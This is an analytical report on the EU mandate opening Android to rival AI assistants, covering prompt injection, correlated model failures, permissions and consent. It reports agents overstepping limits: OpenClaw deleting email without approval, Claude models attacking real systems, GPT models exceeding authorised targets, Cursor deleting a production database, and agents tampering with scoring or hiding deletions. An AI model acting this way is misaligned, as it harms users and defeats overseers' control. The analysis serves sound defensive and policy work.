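The most obvious way an assistant could cause harm is through the microphone. An assistant that waits for a wake word has to process sound all the time, so the risk depends on where that sound goes. In Android's design, the assistant's supplier gets no audio until the phone detects a possible wake word, but has more control after that. Apple points out that the Commission's draft would have let an app keep recording until the user ended the conversation, and would have relied on the app's developer to confirm that someone had said the wake word. A dishonest developer could then treat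 a doubtful sound as a command and keep the microphone open.

Screen capture lets an assistant copy even end-to-end encrypted messages, because the encryption protects a message only between the two phones, and the message has to appear in readable form on the screen. Screen capture also exposes people who never agreed to it, such as the friend at the other end of the chat.

Even a list of installed apps can reveal a lot about a phone's owner, for example if it includes a fertility tracker, a prayer app or an app for people with diabetes. An assistant that operates apps has to know which ones are installed, so its supplier can build a profile from that list without opening any messages.

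Recording can also happen by accident. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr and colleagues played television programmes, news and other audio to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. They found hundreds of sounds that activated the speakers without the wake word, including "unacceptable", which could wake Amazon's Alexa. Wake-word software has changed since then, and the tests used speakers in a room, so the counts are a poor guide to the error rate of a phone in 2026. But a phone can mistake other sounds for its wake word in the same way, and people carry phones into the doctor's surgery and the office as well as the living room.

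In 2019 it emerged that contractors checking Siri's performance for Apple had been listening to users' private conversations, some recorded by accident. Apple apologised and changed its practice. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended Siri recordings, while denying wrongdoing. The episode weakens Apple's argument that a platform owner has an incentive to protect users' privacy and outside developers do not. Apple had a reputation to protect, which may be why it changed its practice, but owning the operating system hadn't prevented the problem.

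Gray Swan measured a success rate for manipulation, but nobody can do the same for supplier abuse, because researchers can observe at least part of what an assistant sends from a phone but not what the company does with it afterwards. Concern about supplier abuse is based on the access itself and on past conduct, and it applies fully to phones.

### When the agent gets it wrong

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had begun deleting her email without her approval. The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email. Yue had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive from her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

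Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job an agent summarizes the earlier part of its record. The summary apparently left out her instruction to wait for approval. She had trusted the agent because it had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

When asked about it afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence that the agent disobeyed deliberately, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

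The same failure could happen on a phone whenever a task is long enough, such as tidying up several years of photos. The user is usually holding the device the agent runs on and may be able to stop it at once, though background execution makes this harder. Unlike deleted email, which can often be recovered, a message sent to the wrong person can't be unread.

Most errors leave the agent stuck and only waste the user's time. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, between 12 and 53 of the 142 tasks ended before the agent reached the content that mattered, because it misread the screen, planned badly or tapped the wrong thing. Better agents will get stuck less often, but the more serious errors, such as ordering 20 cartons of milk instead of two, come from agents competent enough to finish the wrong task.

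### When the agent goes too far

An agent oversteps knowingly when it takes an action despite having information that the action is off limits. This is harder to establish than an error because someone has to show what information the agent had when it acted. The best-documented cases come from tests of AI models' hacking skills.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

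Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned even though they had been misinformed, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The behaviour is better described as reckless than defiant, since the models had permission to attack something but were mistaken about which targets that permission covered.

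Other tests come closer to showing models clearly breaking limits. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. It adds that independent evaluators saw Astra try simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and create fake identities. A newer model can therefore score perfectly on one measure of restraint and still overstep in a different test.

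Of all the evidence here, these results apply least directly to phones. The testers had asked the models to break into things, which users don't ask a taxi-booking assistant to do, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for phones. But the models' habit of treating a limit as an obstacle to the task may carry over. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a taxi but not to use the company credit card, and the personal card has expired. A cautious agent stops and asks. One that puts finishing the task above the user's instructions might pay with the company card, or look through the user's email for another card number. With access to the whole phone, it could do either.

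## How much of the risk comes from the mandate itself?

Attackers can hijack an assistant on an Android phone before August 2027, as SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini showed. The harm caused by the European Commission's decision is only the harm people suffer with it in force minus the harm they would have suffered without it.

That difference varies from person to person. It may be negative for someone who replaces Gemini with a more robust assistant. It is probably largest for people who give deep access to several assistants, pick a weak one, or let a scammer talk them into installing a fake one.

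### What could raise or lower the risk

The mandate will give more companies deep access to the phone, and some of them will be worse at security than Google. One phone can also have several assistants with this access, and each may read the same hostile message. The assistants can also affect one another. For example, if an attacker gets one assistant to write instructions into a calendar entry, another may later read and follow them.

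The deadlines add some pressure, since they apply whether or not defences against prompt injection have improved by then. Under parity, Google can still withhold a new function from everyone, including Gemini, so the pressure is greatest for functions it has already released.

Malware may become easier to disguise as an assistant, because an assistant has a good reason to ask to watch the screen, a request that would look suspicious from a torch app. Apple argues that data theft would also be hard to tell from normal operation, since the draft measures let assistants routinely send users' data to the cloud.

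A successful attack can also do more damage, because a hijacked assistant with screen automation can forward messages from the user's chat app, which an ordinary chatbot app can't do.

The mandate could also reduce some risks. Some rivals may resist attacks better than Gemini does, and official interfaces can replace improvised ones. Home Assistant's wake word is a small example, and control of other apps is a more important one. Hidden screen-reader text can mislead outside agents such as MobileRun. Android itself runs the official alternative, Computer Control, so Google can build checks into it.

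### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that any assistant falls for a certain kind of attack 2% of the time (all figures in this calculation are invented). If a woman uses only Gemini and receives one message containing such an attack, there is a 2% chance that her assistant is hijacked.

Now suppose she has three assistants that all read the message and fail independently. Each resists it with probability 0.98, so all three resist it with probability 0.98³, or about 94.1%. The chance that at least one fails is therefore about 5.9%, which is 3.9 percentage points higher than with one assistant.

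If she replaces Gemini instead, her risk changes only by the difference between the two assistants' failure rates. A rival that fails 2% of the time, as Gemini does, adds no risk. One that fails 1% of the time lowers her risk by one percentage point, and one that fails 5% of the time raises it by three.

The 5.9% figure also depends on all three assistants reading the message. If she uses one assistant for messages and another only for her lights, the second may never read it. Context-aware intelligence makes it more likely that more than one will, because an assistant that offers unprompted suggestions has to read the screen before anyone asks it for help.

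The effect on the population depends on which assistants people choose. Suppose 1,000 Gemini users each receive one attack, and 20 are hijacked on average. After the decision, 700 keep Gemini alone, 200 switch to a rival that fails 1% of the time, and 100 use three assistants that each fail 2% of the time. The expected number of victims is then 14 + 2 + 5.9, or about 22, slightly more than the original 20.

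But if those last 100 people keep Gemini and add one assistant that fails 20% of the time, their risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or 21.6%. Their choice raises the total number of victims to about 38, nearly double, even though they are only a tenth of the users.

People who don't use Gemini would add to these totals if a rival persuaded them to give an assistant deep access for the first time, because all of their risk would be new.

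### When assistants fail together

The risks from different assistants are probably not independent, because two companies may build their assistants on the same model and attackers reuse methods that work.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which ten honest agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, which suggests that a second copy of a model adds little. Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even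 those from different companies.

Those are errors in forecasts and exams, not responses to attacks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can agree more often than they would if their answers were independent, just because some questions are harder than others. The same must be true of attacks, since some are better written than others. It hardly matters to the phone's owner whether her assistants fail together because they were trained similarly or because the attack was well written.

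Each extra assistant adds less to one person's risk when the assistants share weaknesses. Suppose that one attack in ten is strong and succeeds against each assistant 20% of the time, while the other nine never work. The average success rate against each assistant is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of three assistants fails is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 4.9%, compared with 5.9% if their failures were independent. If the three were effectively identical, it would be 2%.

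The strong attacks also make it much more likely that all three assistants fail at once. If failures were independent, the chance that one message succeeds against all three would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. With the strong attacks it is 0.1 × 0.2³, or 8 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. This helps an attacker who sends one message to a million phones without knowing which assistants their owners use.

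Dziemian and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of failure in their competition. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. But when the organisers replayed attacks that had worked against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked against the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. So someone who adds a weak assistant to a strong one takes on nearly all of the weak one's failures.

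### Are the rivals worse than Google?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how uneven the models are. One of its tests measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

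InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, one of them Google's, cheated even more.

Cheating is an imperfect proxy for danger on a phone. The test includes no attacker, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to a hostile message. It also doesn't measure what a supplier does with people's data. Some cheating, such as tampering with a scoring system, has no equivalent in a task like booking a taxi. The tracker also rates models, whereas people install assistants, which add their own filters, confirmation steps and other software. The part of the test about crossing boundaries is more relevant, because an agent that deletes another team's file to finish its job might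 also use a payment card that its user had ruled out. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and makes a similar connection to harm in real use.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures prompt injection directly, in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security, and its tasks aren't phone errands either. *FrontierBreach* ranks the companies differently from the cheating test.

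| Developer | Cheated on tasks (Gray Swan) | Fell for injected instructions (PromptArmor) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 4 | Neon 8.0%, Hydrogen 18.6% | Carbon 2.4%, Argon 4.3% |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 3.6 Flash 22.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% | GPT-6 Astra 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 10.0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Grok 4.7 33.3% |

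Several rows pair different models, so the comparison is rough. Even so, Google's newest models look best on one test and middling on the other. These rankings also change quickly. In its May 2026 submission, Apple reproduced the chart from Dziemian and colleagues' competition to show how vulnerable AI agents are. A Google model scored worst in that chart, and Google was the one company whose assistant already had the access in dispute.

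Rivals as a group therefore can't be called more or less safe than Gemini. Switching between the leading companies probably changes the risk little, but the weakest suppliers are far less safe. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases against the older Grok 4.5. Many Europeans already use ChatGPT, so most people who leave Gemini may well choose a strong model, and the concern is the minority who choose a weak one.

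### Google's security objections

Google makes its fullest public case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, a post of 5 August 2026 by two heads of Android security (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They acknowledge progress since the draft but think the final measures still contain loopholes.

The most serious risk in the mandate is a bypass of the qualification process. According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, the European Commission requires Google to offer users one, so that any app could get screen automation if its user agreed. The Commission doesn't mention this in its questions and answers, where it describes the restricted features as open only to services that meet the conditions. If Google's account is right, requiring a certificate would do little to prevent fraud, since a scammer could talk a victim through the bypass by phone. The added risk would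 then depend heavily on how difficult Google is allowed to make the bypass to use.

They also object that ambient data is open to any app, which they describe as "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". They are right that it is open to any app, but "hidden" is doubtful, because rivals get this access on the same terms as Google and could hide it no more than Google can hide Gemini's.

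Their third complaint is that independent bodies could certify an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone's maker. They want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation, arguing that it has the best information about threats. Google probably does have the best information, but it also competes with the companies applying for approval.

Much of the rest of the post describes how bad fraud already is. It cites $442 billion lost to scams in a year and a claim that such losses equal roughly 1% of world GDP, though $442 billion is nearer 0.4%. The decision did not cause these losses. They show that phones are attractive targets, which makes any new weakness more damaging, but they don't measure the size of the weakness the decision creates.

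Kleidermacher and Liderman also see a conflict between the mandate and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires makers of digital products to limit the ways attackers can reach those products. DEKRA, a testing company, makes the same argument. The mandate and the act are in tension, but Gemini's own access also gives attackers more ways in, and the Commission says the act continues to apply.

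Twelve security professionals signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB. They know the subject, but their employers could earn money from a demanding certification scheme. The signatories endorsed a call to consult security experts closely, which is milder than some of Google's own claims. In the harshest quotation, which was about the April draft, David Rogers of the consultancy Copper Horse called the proposals dangerous for "every citizen of this world".

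### Does vetting by phone makers already work?

9to5Google's *EU demands opening Android access and Search data to rivals* quotes a July statement in which Google claims that phone makers already vet assistants well. If that is true, the decision replaces an effective vetting process with an untested one.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, is the obvious example. Samsung announced in *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* that users of its new flagship phones could summon Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button. The assistant works inside Samsung's Notes, Clock, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar apps and some third-party apps. Android Authority had earlier found code in Perplexity's app for Samsung's own wake-word services, so Perplexity got this access from Samsung, not through a route open to every Android developer.

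Outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Samsung checked Perplexity. TechRepublic's *Samsung Adds Perplexity to Galaxy AI on Flagship Devices* notes that the announcement gave no details about data handling or policy controls. Phone makers also have commercial reasons for picking a partner, and Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Samsung was in talks to invest in Perplexity. Two months later Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a comment on Reddit could make Perplexity's Comet browser hand over a user's email address and a login code. Comet is a different product, so its flaw doesn't prove that the assistant on Samsung's phones is unsafe, but it does show that a company that a phone maker trusts can still have trouble with prompt injection.

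An older case is more direct evidence against Google's claim. In 2019 Google itself described how malware named Triada got onto new Android phones. Some manufacturers wanted extra features, such as unlocking by face, and sent their system software to an outside developer to add them, but the software came back infected. Larger manufacturers are presumably more careful, but "phone makers" also includes many smaller companies.

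The most far-reaching deal so far was in China, between ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE. In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. ZTE had given the assistant system-level permission to read the screen and imitate taps, so it could compare prices across shopping apps and fill a basket. Within days, users reported that Tencent's chat app WeChat had logged them out, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. Alibaba's apps and several banks' apps also blocked the assistant or showed warnings. ByteDance then restricted the assistant's use in financial apps and some games.

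ZTE's approval clearly didn't satisfy the companies whose apps the assistant was operating. Banking apps check for automated taps because malware produces them, and an authorised agent produces them too. But the reaction of Tencent and Alibaba is poor evidence of how dangerous Doubao was, because they also had commercial reasons to object. Both compete with ByteDance and have their own AI assistants, and users don't see advertisements when an agent shops for them.

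It may be a better guide to what will happen in Europe. If banks and shops block screen automation, the benefit and added risk of the Android decision will be smaller than its text suggests. If they block rivals but allow Gemini, users will lose the choice the decision was meant to give them.

Vetting by phone makers has some value because it keeps the number of suppliers small and gives each supplier a partner with a reputation to lose. But Google has published no evidence of how well the vetting works, and the resulting deals are either narrow, like Samsung's, or short-lived, like much of ByteDance's.

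### The malware that already has this access

Android has long let apps read the screen and press buttons in other apps, so that blind people can use a phone by ear. Criminals have also used these accessibility functions. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that used them to read other apps, intercept login codes and fill in transfer forms inside genuine banking apps. In early 2022 the security company NCC Group found SharkBot in Google's app store, posing as an antivirus program.

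Apple also lists three more recent banking trojans that laid fake screens over real apps to capture passwords. One also targeted WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The draft measures would have let an assistant display content over whatever app the user had open, and Apple warns that a malicious assistant could place a fake login page over a bank's real one.

The precedent fits in one important way. Google made Android's powerful accessibility functions available to apps with a good reason to use them, relied on users' consent, and then spent years dealing with criminals who tricked users into consenting. Google has repeatedly tightened the rules. Since Android 13, for example, an app downloaded from a website can't use these functions until the user lifts a restriction in the settings. Fraudsters responded by coaching victims through the extra steps.

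It fits less well as a measure of added risk. A criminal who can persuade someone to install an app and grant it accessibility access can already do most of what screen automation allows, so a second route adds less risk than the first did. The second route also requires certification, which the first never did, though the bypass may make that requirement meaningless. The decision could, however, give criminals a better cover story, because "let your new assistant control your apps" will be a normal request.

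Once legitimate agents can use Computer Control, they no longer need the accessibility functions. Google could then reserve those functions more strictly for tools that serve disabled people. The Commission's questions and answers don't require this, but it would protect users by closing off some of the access that malware uses today.

### Did an EU rule cause the CrowdStrike outage?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's software ran partly in the Windows kernel, where one error can crash the whole computer. A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft could not close off Windows as Apple had closed off the Mac, because of an understanding it had reached with the European Commission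 in 2009.

The outage is a weaker warning about the Android decision than it first seems, because Microsoft's 2009 undertaking left it free to move security products out of the kernel. Microsoft had agreed to let outside security products use the same programming interfaces as its own, so it could have built a safer interface outside the kernel and moved its own products there too. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law, and that it had never raised a security concern about the undertaking. After the outage, Microsoft started building a way for security products to run outside the kernel.

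The undertaking still probably made the safer design less attractive, without ruling it out. Because it required equal treatment, Microsoft couldn't shut others out of the kernel without moving its own software out too, and the company had little reason to do that work before 2024.

Similarly, if Google thinks giving ChatGPT direct control of apps is too dangerous, it can put a supervised layer between ChatGPT and the apps, provided that Gemini goes through an equally effective one. This is close to Apple's trusted OS agent, except that the platform's own assistant would need the same supervision.

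In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. The Android features don't put a rival's code in the kernel, so a faulty assistant is unlikely to leave millions of phones unable to start. CrowdStrike's error affected so many computers partly because so many organisations had bought the same product. A wider choice of assistants would limit how many phones one supplier's bad update could affect.

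The outage showed that a certified product can fail because of a later update, which is more worrying for phones. CrowdStrike was a respected supplier, and Microsoft had certified its kernel driver, but the fault lay in a data file that CrowdStrike could update without a new certificate. An assistant's model usually runs in a data centre, where its supplier can change it overnight.

### What open banking did differently

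The EU's second Payment Services Directive is the best precedent for the hope that official access can be safer than a workaround. Since 2018 it has required banks to let other companies read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. Many of these companies had previously asked customers for their banking passwords and logged in as them, which exposed everything the customer could see and do. The directive and its technical standards pushed them towards interfaces on which they have to identify themselves.

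But the directive also had safeguards beyond its access rules. A company that starts payments needs a licence from a national regulator, and insurance or a similar guarantee. If money leaves an account without the customer's approval, the bank normally refunds the customer and can then recover the loss from the payment company if that company was at fault. The Commission's questions and answers on Android mention certification for five features, but not insurance or a rule on refunds.

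The Android measures are also on a faster schedule. EU legislators adopted the directive in 2015, and its main security standards took effect almost four years later, in September 2019. Google has just over a year to implement most of the Android measures.

Payments were also easier to open. A payment company requests one transfer, with a stated amount and recipient, and the customer usually confirms it through the bank's own security check. Nobody can specify so precisely what an assistant may do on a phone. A payment company's software also doesn't follow instructions contained in text written by strangers. Licences and liability can discourage a careless or dishonest supplier, but they can't make a language model distinguish its user's words from an attacker's.

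## Can permissions and consent keep an agent within bounds?

A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's words from an attacker's, so a phone needs limits that hold even when an attacker's instructions have changed what the model does. Permissions hold in that case because the operating system enforces them outside the model. If an assistant has no permission to send messages, a hidden instruction can't make it send one. But an assistant that carries out everyday tasks needs that permission, so a hijacked assistant will usually have it too.

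### How Android grants access now

Android grants install-time permissions, such as internet access, without asking the user. An app has to ask the user for runtime permissions, such as access to contacts, while it is running. The user can limit access to location, the camera or the microphone to a single session. System-only permissions go to software that carries the operating system's signature or that the phone's maker has preinstalled, and users can't grant them to an ordinary app.

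Only one app at a time can be the default assistant, and this restriction has also worked as a crude safety limit on how many assistants have deep access. The European Commission's order removes this limit for the 11 features.

App Functions, Android's system for structured integration, has its own controls. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* describes a function as something an app makes available to "trusted, system-privileged applications", meaning agents. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, a developer marks the functions that agents may use, and Android adds them to an index on the phone. An agent searches the index, picks a function that fits the user's request (creating a note, for example), fills in the details and runs it. The agent needs a special permission to find or run functions, and Android Developers add that a function runs only while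 it is enabled.

*Add AppFunctions related permissions*, Fahrezi's change to Android's source code, reserved that permission for system or preloaded apps in the assistant role. It reserved a second permission, with no opt-out, for the system's own intelligence apps. An assistant downloaded by the user fitted neither description, and this is the kind of barrier the Commission's order is meant to remove. App Functions is still in beta, and Android Developers warn that a future release will stop respecting one of its user-control settings, so the controls may differ by August 2027.

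For screen automation, the controls under the order will be the user's consent, the separate virtual window and any certificate that Google requires.

### Why these permissions fit agents badly

A permission gives an app access to a resource, such as text messages, but doesn't limit what the app may use it for. Someone who lets an assistant read her messages to find an address also lets it read her login codes. Apple cites a case from April 2026 in which Cursor, an AI coding agent, ran into a minor technical problem and used a permission granted for an unrelated purpose to delete a company's production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

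Permissions also outlast the task. Unless the user chose a one-time grant, an assistant that was given access to messages in March to book a taxi can still read them in June. Android withdraws permissions from apps that have gone unused for months, but people use a good assistant every day, so it would keep its access.

The prompts also come one at a time, so users are never asked whether they accept the combination of permissions, which is where the danger lies. Suppose an assistant asks to read notifications and later asks to send messages. Each request is reasonable for an assistant, but together they supply all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Even without permission to send messages, the assistant could send data out over the internet, because it got internet access at installation without a prompt.

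Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that install-time permissions assume the developer knows in advance what the app will need, whereas an agent works this out only after it receives a request. Runtime prompts suit apps that need a handful of resources, but an agent may need several for a single task, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as doing the task herself.

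### Choosing from a menu or pressing the buttons

An assistant can act in another app through structured integration or screen automation, and the choice greatly affects what Android can check.

With structured integration, an agent sends a message by calling a function with the recipient and the text. Android can check which function the agent is calling and with what details, so it could apply a rule such as "ask the user before sending anything to a number that isn't in her contacts". The app's developer can also leave out dangerous actions or add their own checks. For example, a bank could offer a function that shows the balance but none that makes a transfer.

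With screen automation, Android registers an agent's action as a tap at a certain place on the screen. The system would have to interpret the screen to determine whether the tap opens a menu or confirms a payment. The agent can press any button a person could, including those that developers never expected software to use. Apple points out that protections inside apps were mostly designed around human users, whose sessions and requests follow predictable patterns. The agent also processes everything on the screen, including advertisements and messages from strangers.

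Structured integration is therefore the safer design, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. A function that fetches the user's latest emails also fetches any hostile instructions in them. Structured integration also works only where developers have added support for it, so screen automation remains more useful.

### Can an app refuse to be automated?

Apps can stay out of structured integration, but neither the European Commission nor Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the final measures mentions such a choice for screen automation. App developers therefore can't count on a right to refuse it.

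However, the order does not seem to stop a bank from protecting itself. The DMA binds Google and does not require a bank to admit anyone's agent. A bank can look for automated taps and block them, as WeChat and several Chinese banks did with ByteDance's assistant. If Android gives apps a switch to turn off automation by Gemini, parity seems to allow that switch to block rival agents too, but probably not rival agents alone.

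Whether apps can refuse screen automation affects how developers treat App Functions. If apps can't refuse it, developers gain little by staying out of structured integration, because agents will operate their apps anyway by a method that is harder to supervise. Developers would then have a reason to offer a safe set of functions. If apps can refuse both, many probably will, and rival assistants will be able to do much less than the Commission hopes. A sensible compromise would let an app refuse automation on particular screens, such as payment confirmation, for every assistant, including Gemini.

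Apple warns of a similar reaction from developers who share data through AppSearch. They share it because Android limits who can read it, and some may stop if those limits are removed. This concern applies more to the draft measures than to the final ones, which still let developers choose what to share with other assistants and allow Google to require a certificate.

### What people allow when an agent asks

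Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people answer an agent's requests for data. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant on a website, and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require. Participants could agree or refuse, and could make either answer permanent or choose to be asked again next time.

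The researchers primed participants to think about privacy and warned them at every question that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. Even so, only 3.0% of participants never granted too much access, and nine in ten granted too much on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Nobody got every decision right, and 18.7% got at least 90% right.

Participants also withheld data that the task needed, and only 8.9% never did so. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time. They were much more willing to share data that seemed harmless, even when its purpose was unclear. For example, they unnecessarily shared the name of a workspace in Slack, an office chat service, in 88.9% of cases. So people do pay attention to how sensitive the data is. This helps when a permission prompt is for a passport number, but it helps less when the prompt is for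 access to the screen, because a single "Allow" covers both the workspace name and the passport.

Apple uses the study to argue that consent doesn't work, but misreports its most striking number. Apple says that 78.2% of users consented when agents wrongly declared data necessary. The figure is a share of decisions, not users, and covers only cases in which the participants also mistook the data for necessary. When they recognised that the assistant didn't need something, they refused 62.5% of the time. The 78.2% therefore shows only that people usually consent when they share the agent's mistake.

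Some participants also became more careful when the agent requested unnecessary data. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and more participants permanently refused at least one request.

But even Wu and colleagues' own numbers are a problem for a system that relies on consent, because people who knew the data was unnecessary still shared it more than a third of the time. The study involved no real data, so participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, but they also had no task to finish and no pressure to tap "Allow". They decided only whether to share named pieces of data. Judging what might follow from letting software operate a phone is harder, and people are unlikely to do better at it.

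A phone agent may also answer a permission prompt itself, and the quickest way to finish its task is to tap "Allow". *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested phone agents with artificial permission requests and found that they did not consistently grant as little as possible. Their answers depended on the task and on which app seemed to be asking. The tests used one agent program and five Android apps, so they can't show how common the problem is. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, is for Android to keep its own permission prompts out of any agent's reach and show them to the user.

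### How much can the Commission rest on consent?

The European Commission relies on users' consent for every feature and forbids Google from adding friction for rivals' users. The April draft, which Apple quotes, was more detailed. It required Google to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts" and let developers explain their use of data "in their own language" and ask for consent "from inside the application".

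Apple objects that a dishonest developer would write a reassuring explanation, and that people need reminders of access they granted long ago. It also cites a survey by Viktorija Paneva and others in which 120 people looked at permission requests from augmented reality apps. Participants confused camera access with photo gallery access, both of which are much simpler than continuous screen access.

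Apple is right that consent alone can't keep an agent within bounds. The final measures rely on consent alone for ambient data, but not for the five restricted features, provided that certification works. If Kleidermacher and Liderman are right that users must be able to bypass certification, consent will also be the last safeguard on screen automation.

More prompts wouldn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) simulates a day in which an assistant sorts out an inbox and calendar, gets the user to the airport and finishes a trip plan. The assistant takes 18 actions, and one group of participants has to allow or deny each one. At that rate, a person would answer more than 6,500 prompts a year. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' supervision of agents varied with their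 trust, the time they had and how tired they were. If software practitioners get tired of checking, other users presumably will too.

The Commission's rule against unnecessary friction is defensible, as long as "unnecessary" is read literally. A tenth reminder that an assistant can read the calendar does little good, but a pause before a payment is worth the annoyance. Google should be free to require that pause for third-party agents if it requires the same for Gemini.

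### Permissions that last for one task

A better permission would cover only the task and expire when the task ends. For "Book me a taxi to the address my friend just sent", Android might allow the assistant to read that friend's messages from the past hour and make one booking in the taxi app for up to €40. An assistant hijacked during the task could then waste up to €40 but couldn't forward the user's inbox.

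Someone has to set these limits for every request. If the user does it, the assistant doesn't save her much work. If the assistant's own model does it after reading her messages, an attacker can influence the limits. The assistant may also have to change its plan. If the friend sent the address by email, for example, the assistant needs more access than it was given, but it must not be able to grant itself that access. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

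Wu and colleagues tried to automate the decision with an assistant that predicts whether a user would allow a permission request, based on the user's earlier answers and those of similar people. It matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time, but wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests users would have refused. At that rate, an agent that made 20 such requests a week would be wrongly granted about three. When the researchers limited the assistant to high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

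These figures measure agreement with the user, not safety. Someone who habitually grants too much access would get a permission assistant that does the same. Wu and colleagues present the assistant as a proof of concept, and it would be most useful for sparing people routine questions, such as those about music preferences.

### Asking before what can't be undone

Confirmation works best for the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying, deleting files or sending a message. The check has to be enforced outside the model. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was only text, which OpenClaw apparently lost. If the email service itself had refused to delete anything without her confirmation, losing the instruction wouldn't have mattered.

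The operating system should also write the question that asks the user to approve an action, because a hijacked assistant that describes its own action may present a payment to a stranger as a delivery fee. With structured integration, Android can show the recipient and amount from the function call. If the agent uses screen automation instead, Android may detect only that it is trying to press a button labelled "Confirm", and so has to depend on the app's own check, such as a fingerprint.

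Requiring confirmation mainly hinders background tasks. An assistant that has to wait for approval can't finish a supermarket order while the user's phone is locked and in a bag. Confirmation can also miss a leak that doesn't look like an action, such as a request for a web page whose address contains private data. A rule about irreversible actions has to cover these leaks too, because a disclosure can't be undone.

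### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

An agent can also plan its actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system that works this way. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the emails and web pages and can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as an address. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block a step that would send a bank statement to an address supplied by a stranger.

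CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of simulated office tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest reduction, and the protection doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues gave their phone agents warnings, more than a third of attacks still succeeded.

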